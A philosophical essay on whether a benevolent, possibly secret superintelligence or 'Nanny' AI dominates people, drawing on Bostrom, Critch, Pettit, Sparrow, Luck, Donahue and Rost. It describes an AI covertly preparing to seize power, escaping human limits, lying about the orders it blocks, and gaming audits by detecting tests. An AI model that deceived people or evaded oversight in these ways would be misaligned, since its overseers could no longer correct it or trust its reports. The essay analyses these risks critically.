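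A singleton would coerce anyone strong enough to challenge it, including governments. It wouldn't have to be secret, since a world parliament could be a singleton and sit in public. But an AI system becoming a singleton would have a reason to hide while others could still stop it. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) includes a phase of covert preparation in its description of how an AI might seize power against its makers' wishes. A benevolent system could have the same reason to prepare in secret.

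Bostrom gave an argument for much stronger policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asks what happens if one destroys the civilisation that draws it. Nuclear bombs happen to need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and an electric current, governments could not have kept the ingredients away from people. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80.

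Bostrom therefore considers a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software monitors the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them. This would coerce every person on earth, and Bostrom doesn't say that the world should build it. But if the bombs were that easy to make, it isn't obvious what else would work.

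Nobody could hide the tags, but the list of things the software looked for would almost have to be secret, because people could use it as instructions for building the bomb. That is about as good a reason as there could be for hiding a rule. The secrecy is still compatible with second-order publicity, since citizens could vote for the tags knowing that a secret list existed and roughly why.

### Shutting down every rival

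A "pivotal act" is one large action that turns humanity away from a dangerous path. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes people who argue, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously, that one team with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down every other AGI project because they think this is the best or only way to reduce the risk of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models. He says this is an illustration, not what he would actually do.

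The act would coerce the other developers and, in Yudkowsky's example, anyone who owned the chips, including hospitals and teenagers with gaming computers. Nearly every version would have to stay secret until it happened, even if its supporters didn't value secrecy for its own sake. If a laboratory announced that it would soon disable its rivals' computers, the rivals might attack first, or the laboratory's own government might seize it. The plan therefore fails Kant's publicity test, as does a large state's plan to absorb its neighbours.

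A defender can answer that the test gives the wrong answer here, because a rival about to kill everyone has no just complaint. If a laboratory knew that a competitor would release a lethal system on Friday and that no government would act before Monday, insisting that the laboratory wait would be strange. This argument from self-defence works only if the laboratory is right about its competitor, its own system and how much time is left.

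Critch thinks the arguments for pivotal acts are flawed and that accepting them harms an institution. The harm seems plausible. Rivals who suspected a laboratory of planning a pivotal act would have a reason to hurry and to stop sharing safety research, and the laboratory's own staff would have to wonder which of their colleagues would end up in charge of the world.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change through many separate acts. For example, governments could agree to inspect data centres, and chip makers could refuse to supply anyone who turned inspectors away. Critch accepts that this takes more coordination, but he thinks it involves less extreme risk-taking. Most of the process could also happen in public. This approach would be too slow to stop a release on Friday, but a laboratory that had spent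 years preparing for that Friday could have tried it during that time.

### The kindly master

All these plans would go badly if the power-holder stopped being benevolent. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people would have a complaint even if it stayed benevolent. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he takes up the Roman view that a slave with a kindly master is still a slave. Even if the master lets him do as he likes all his life, he does so only with the master's permission. Pettit sees a similar relationship where an employer can fire a worker at will, or where a husband has powers over his wife that she doesn't have over him, even if he wishes he didn't have them.

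Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. He calls this freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your choices. Laws interfere with people too, but Pettit thinks a state need not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it.

He offers two practical tests. Citizens pass the "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. A government passes the "tough-luck test" if people who dislike one of its decisions can reasonably put it down to bad luck. They can do that only if they share control over the people who decide, because otherwise the decision may come from someone hostile or indifferent to them.

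In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit argues that if someone can already interfere with you whenever he chooses, you are under his power now, however unlikely he is to use it. This answers the objection that a power nobody will use does no harm. Pettit distinguishes this case from the possibility that someone might one day gain power over you, which is a reason to worry only as far as it is likely. By this standard, a laboratory that might someday build a superintelligence doesn't yet dominate anyone with it, but it will if it succeeds and knows what its system can do.

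### A friendly machine with nobody above it

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He starts with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets if we are lucky. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow thinks they have missed what is wrong with being a pet. His argument runs as follows:

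1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. Power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to respect the interests of those affected, as they themselves see them.
3. People can force a ruler to do this only if they can demand reasons and, if the reasons don't convince them, stop the ruler. Their ultimate check is to overthrow it.
4. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
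5. Its power over people would therefore be arbitrary, and they would be unfree, however friendly it was.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it.

Sparrow takes the claim about a superintelligence's power from the people he is criticising. They worry about making a superintelligence friendly because they doubt that anyone could control it, so they can't readily reply that it would be easy to control. They could say that the AI would only carry out what people had decided, as civil servants are supposed to do. Sparrow accepts that machines can be useful in this way. But civil servants who ignore their instructions can be sacked, and the AI would follow its instructions only for as long as it wanted to.

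Some designers hope to guarantee that a superintelligence would always want to protect us. Sparrow replies that a machine that could harm us if it wanted to still has us at its mercy, even if it never will want to. He argues that we would be free only if the machine were unable to turn against us. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as a genuine agent. Our idea of what is good for us might also change while the machine's stayed fixed.

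Pettit's recent work suggests that even a machine with fixed plans could dominate people. In his example, lifeguards follow a few set plans, such as what to do when a swimmer gets cramp, but they would still dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. So a Nanny that only worked through a list of forbidden experiments could dominate scientists without having a sophisticated mind.

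Sparrow concedes that there may be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he says we should see this possibility as a threat, not a promise. An obvious candidate is a world where people can make nuclear bombs at home. His argument therefore shows that protection by a superintelligence has a serious drawback even when nothing goes wrong, but not that we should always refuse it.

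### Would we want God to exist?

Luck (2024) replied to Sparrow the next year in *Freedom, AI and God*. In Luck's summary, Sparrow argues that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, so we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck focuses on the last step and tests it by replacing the AI with God.

Here, God means any being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI. People can't overthrow God or deal with him as equals, and his kindness doesn't give them control over what he does. So if Sparrow's argument is sound, we should hope that God doesn't exist. Many people hope that he does, including some who don't believe in him. Luck finds no difference between God and the AI that would let them keep this hope while accepting Sparrow's argument.

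Luck ends by questioning whether we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity grows rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI and decides to wipe out any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. The aliens die unless the AI can act against humanity's interests, in which case it saves them. Luck considers the future in which they survive better, even though the AI dominates us in it. He therefore thinks we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while something has the power to stop us when stopping us is right.

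His other example is parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't give children proper care and intimacy without some power to dominate them. Luck acknowledges that adults aren't children, and says he only wants to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

Luck does show that, and Sparrow would probably agree, given his concession. The comparison with God is less convincing as a reason to want a particular machine. God is good by definition here, but people would have to find out whether an AI was good, and Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. A company that builds a superintelligence also chooses its goals and then subjects everyone else to it, whereas nobody has to decide whether to create God. And parents lose most of their power when their children grow up, while a court can remove a badly treated child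 sooner.

The story about the aliens also makes the AI look better than it would in ordinary use. In the story, humanity is caught planning a massacre, but almost none of the people a Nanny watched would be doing anything like that.

### A master nobody knows about

Pettit says that people can be dominated without being aware of it, and may learn only afterwards that they once lived under another's power. On his view, a man who grows up believing he is free is dominated if a neighbour secretly holds papers that make him the neighbour's slave, even if the neighbour never uses or mentions them.

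Niko Kolodny, the philosopher whom Pettit is answering, thinks the main evil is subordination, or being placed beneath someone else. He thinks this can happen only if people are aware of the difference in power. Secrecy therefore spares the man from flattering his neighbour or lying awake worrying about him. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats do to their owners, but they can't pander to one they don't know exists.

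Defenders of secrecy should emphasise this more than they usually do, because fear and flattery would spoil many lives under a known master. But the man's peace of mind rests on a mistake. The eyeball test is useful because people mostly know what power others have over them, and the neighbour has made sure that this man doesn't. Because he doesn't know he has a master, he also can't ask for his freedom or save up to buy it.

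Whether secrecy adds a further wrong depends partly on how the Nanny keeps the secret. Pettit counts both removing an option and misrepresenting one as interference. Suppose a Nanny blocks a biologist's order for equipment. If it also tells her that the supplier has run out, it has interfered with her a second time. The lie needs its own justification, because the Nanny might have prevented just as much harm by blocking the order and saying nothing. The biologist will put the delay down to bad luck. Pettit's tough-luck test was supposed to ensure that people who think this are right, but she is wrong because the Nanny caused the delay.

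Secrecy does more damage to people's ability to end the domination. Pettit argues that citizens control a government partly by contesting what it does, which requires information about its performance and somewhere to complain, such as the courts, the media or the streets. The biologist may live in a country with excellent courts, but she has no reason to complain to them about an empty shelf because she doesn't know she has been coerced.

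If Sparrow is right that nobody could overthrow a true superintelligence, telling people that it exists would not make them free. So secrecy matters most when people could still stop the AI, as with weaker systems such as Goertzel's Nanny, or stronger ones in their early years.

Even people with no power to stop the machine would have some use for the truth. The biologist could give up a line of research that the machine will never let her finish. And if the machine is really friendly, people could ask it to stop. They would still depend on its goodwill, but a friendly machine ought to take the request seriously. If it hides because it expects them to ask, it overrules them without hearing their reasons.

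### What a people can achieve

Republicans complain about the power a superintelligence would have, while Sean Donahue's complaint is about what people would no longer get to do. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), he argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions, don't apply to rule by an AI that decides better than any human or group of humans. For instance, one familiar worry is that educated people given more power will favour their own class, but an AI need not belong to a class.

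Donahue thinks epistocracy is still fundamentally flawed, because it gives a people, as a group, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Individuals could be as brave or generous as ever under AI rule, but they could not end a great injustice together.

The abolition of slavery in most of the British Empire, which Parliament voted for in 1833, shows both the appeal of this idea and a difficulty with it. Abolition followed decades of petitions and boycotts in Britain and a large revolt by slaves in Jamaica. A wise AI might have ordered it fifty years earlier, which would have left the British with less to be proud of. But the people who get credit for a moral achievement are often not the ones who suffer until it happens, and few people enslaved during those fifty years would have thought British pride a good reason to wait.

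Donahue's objection is therefore weak against a machine that only prevents catastrophes. A people must survive to achieve anything, and one whose Nanny stops engineered plagues can still reform its own prisons. The objection gets stronger as the machine takes on more tasks. If an AI chose every law, citizens would have very little left to accomplish together.

If the AI ruled in secret, people would have a false record of achievement. They might celebrate a peace treaty every year without knowing that the AI had made every alternative impossible. They wouldn't feel that anything was missing, but they would have a mistaken idea of what they were capable of, and might rely on it later when the AI was no longer there to help.

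### Rulers whom nobody can follow

A government can also be too clever for its citizens to supervise. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways, and examines what would happen to those theories if this stopped being true.

Rost makes his example as moderate as he can. A superintelligence has authority over one area, such as checking that countries obey a treaty, and it honestly tries to do its job. Existing governments keep everything else. People can override or dissolve the arrangement, and they have to renew it regularly. Rost judges it by six standards and finds that it fails four for reasons that no particular design would remove. Its authority would tend to spread, because people would keep giving more work to a system that did everything better. A single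 system would also be a single point of failure. Rost thinks cleverer institutions might deal with those two problems, but that philosophers need new theories to deal with the other two, legitimacy and non-domination.

Accountability is not one of the four. Rost classes its failure as contingent, meaning technical progress might fix it, though he has doubts. A central bank has to publish its reasoning, answer questions from legislators and accept that the government can replace its leaders. If it explains itself badly, legislators can still see that prices are rising too fast and appoint someone else. With a superintelligence, all these checks depend on whether the overseers can judge its work. If they can't, they won't understand its explanations, know what to ask or recognise when to replace it.

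Rost distinguishes opaque systems, whose reasoning we lack the tools to see, from incomprehensible ones, whose reasoning no human could follow even if all of it were visible. He expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people can't.

This is only partly right, because an answer can be hard to find and easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. If an AI says that a certain parcel contains nerve gas, a chemist can test the parcel without knowing how the AI chose it. She can't test a claim that some harmless-looking research will lead to disaster in thirty years. An AI that acted only on claims people could check would be much easier to supervise, but it would miss many of the dangers that made people want a protector.

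Rost judges a superintelligence by democratic standards, which someone might complain it was bound to fail. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so the standards don't condemn everything. That is reasonable, but it won't persuade someone who judges governments only by their results. Rost's better reply to that person is that the AI might be the only one able to tell whether its results were measured with the right figures.

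### A vote, a switch and an auditor

A public vote is the most natural answer to the charge that a protective AI has no right to rule. If large majorities in every country approved a Nanny for fifty years, including a rule on when it may act in secret, it would have an authority that no laboratory could give it. A pivotal act approved this way would also resemble much more closely the shared process that Critch prefers. Donahue might even count the vote as an achievement, as we might admire a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend.

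But a man who agrees to become a slave is still a slave afterwards. If the voting age is 18, nobody under 68 will have had a say fifty years after the vote. Rost proposes regular renewal, which would help if people could really refuse it. They would also need to know how the Nanny had behaved, and if it acted in secret, they would be voting on a record it had compiled itself.

By Sparrow's argument, people need the power to switch the machine off, or something like it. Rost explains why this is hard to get. A superintelligence could otherwise escape the limits people set, so it will let people correct it only if it wants to or if someone has found a design it can't beat, and nobody has demonstrated such a design. He also says it might work out for itself that it can govern well only if it keeps people's trust. That would be welcome, but people would again be relying on its opinion.

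If the switch does work, it matters who holds it. A president with sole control could dominate everyone else by threatening to withdraw the Nanny's protection. If any of ten governments could turn the Nanny off, no single one could dominate the rest this way, but a government planning an attack could turn it off first. Requiring several governments to agree would make this less likely, but it would also make the Nanny harder to stop if it were harmful.

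A switch that works only sometimes is still worth having. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is 10 per cent and a Nanny would reduce it to 2 per cent, but the Nanny might turn harmful and do equal damage. If we simply add the two risks, a Nanny without a switch makes people safer only if its chance of turning harmful is below 8 per cent. With a switch that would stop a harmful Nanny three times out of four, that limit rises to 32 per cent.

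Suppose the Nanny works in secret, so people notice only half the time that it has turned harmful. The switch then stops it in three cases out of eight, and the limit falls to 12.8 per cent. These numbers are invented and leave out the loss of freedom, but they show how much secrecy can reduce a switch's value. They also suggest that Sparrow treats control too much like an all-or-nothing matter. As Luck notes, Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, so people with an unreliable switch are less dominated than people with none.

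Auditors could provide some of the scrutiny that secrecy prevents. An auditor with the list of blocked orders could test a sample of them and check whether the Nanny blocked scientists in poor countries more often than others, without understanding how it worked. Rost warns that a superintelligence might anticipate how its overseers would measure its performance and influence the results. To guard against this, auditors could pick their samples at random and place harmless orders that looked suspicious. A clever enough machine might still detect those orders, as current models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Auditors could use another AI to help them, but someone would then have to check that AI, which is the same difficulty that citizens of the Culture have with their Minds.

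For a narrow system that is only somewhat cleverer than people, the three measures together come close to what Pettit asks of a government. Citizens would have authorised the system, someone they trusted could see what it did, and they could shut it down. With a full superintelligence, each measure would work only if the machine allowed it, so people would again be subject to a kindly master. This is a reason to prefer the weakest system that can prevent the disaster.

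In some cases, no weaker system might be enough, and Luck may then be right that people should accept a master. But they could be sure of being able to refuse only before anyone builds it. A laboratory that hid its plans until the machine was running would take that choice away, even if the machine was as kind as its makers hoped.
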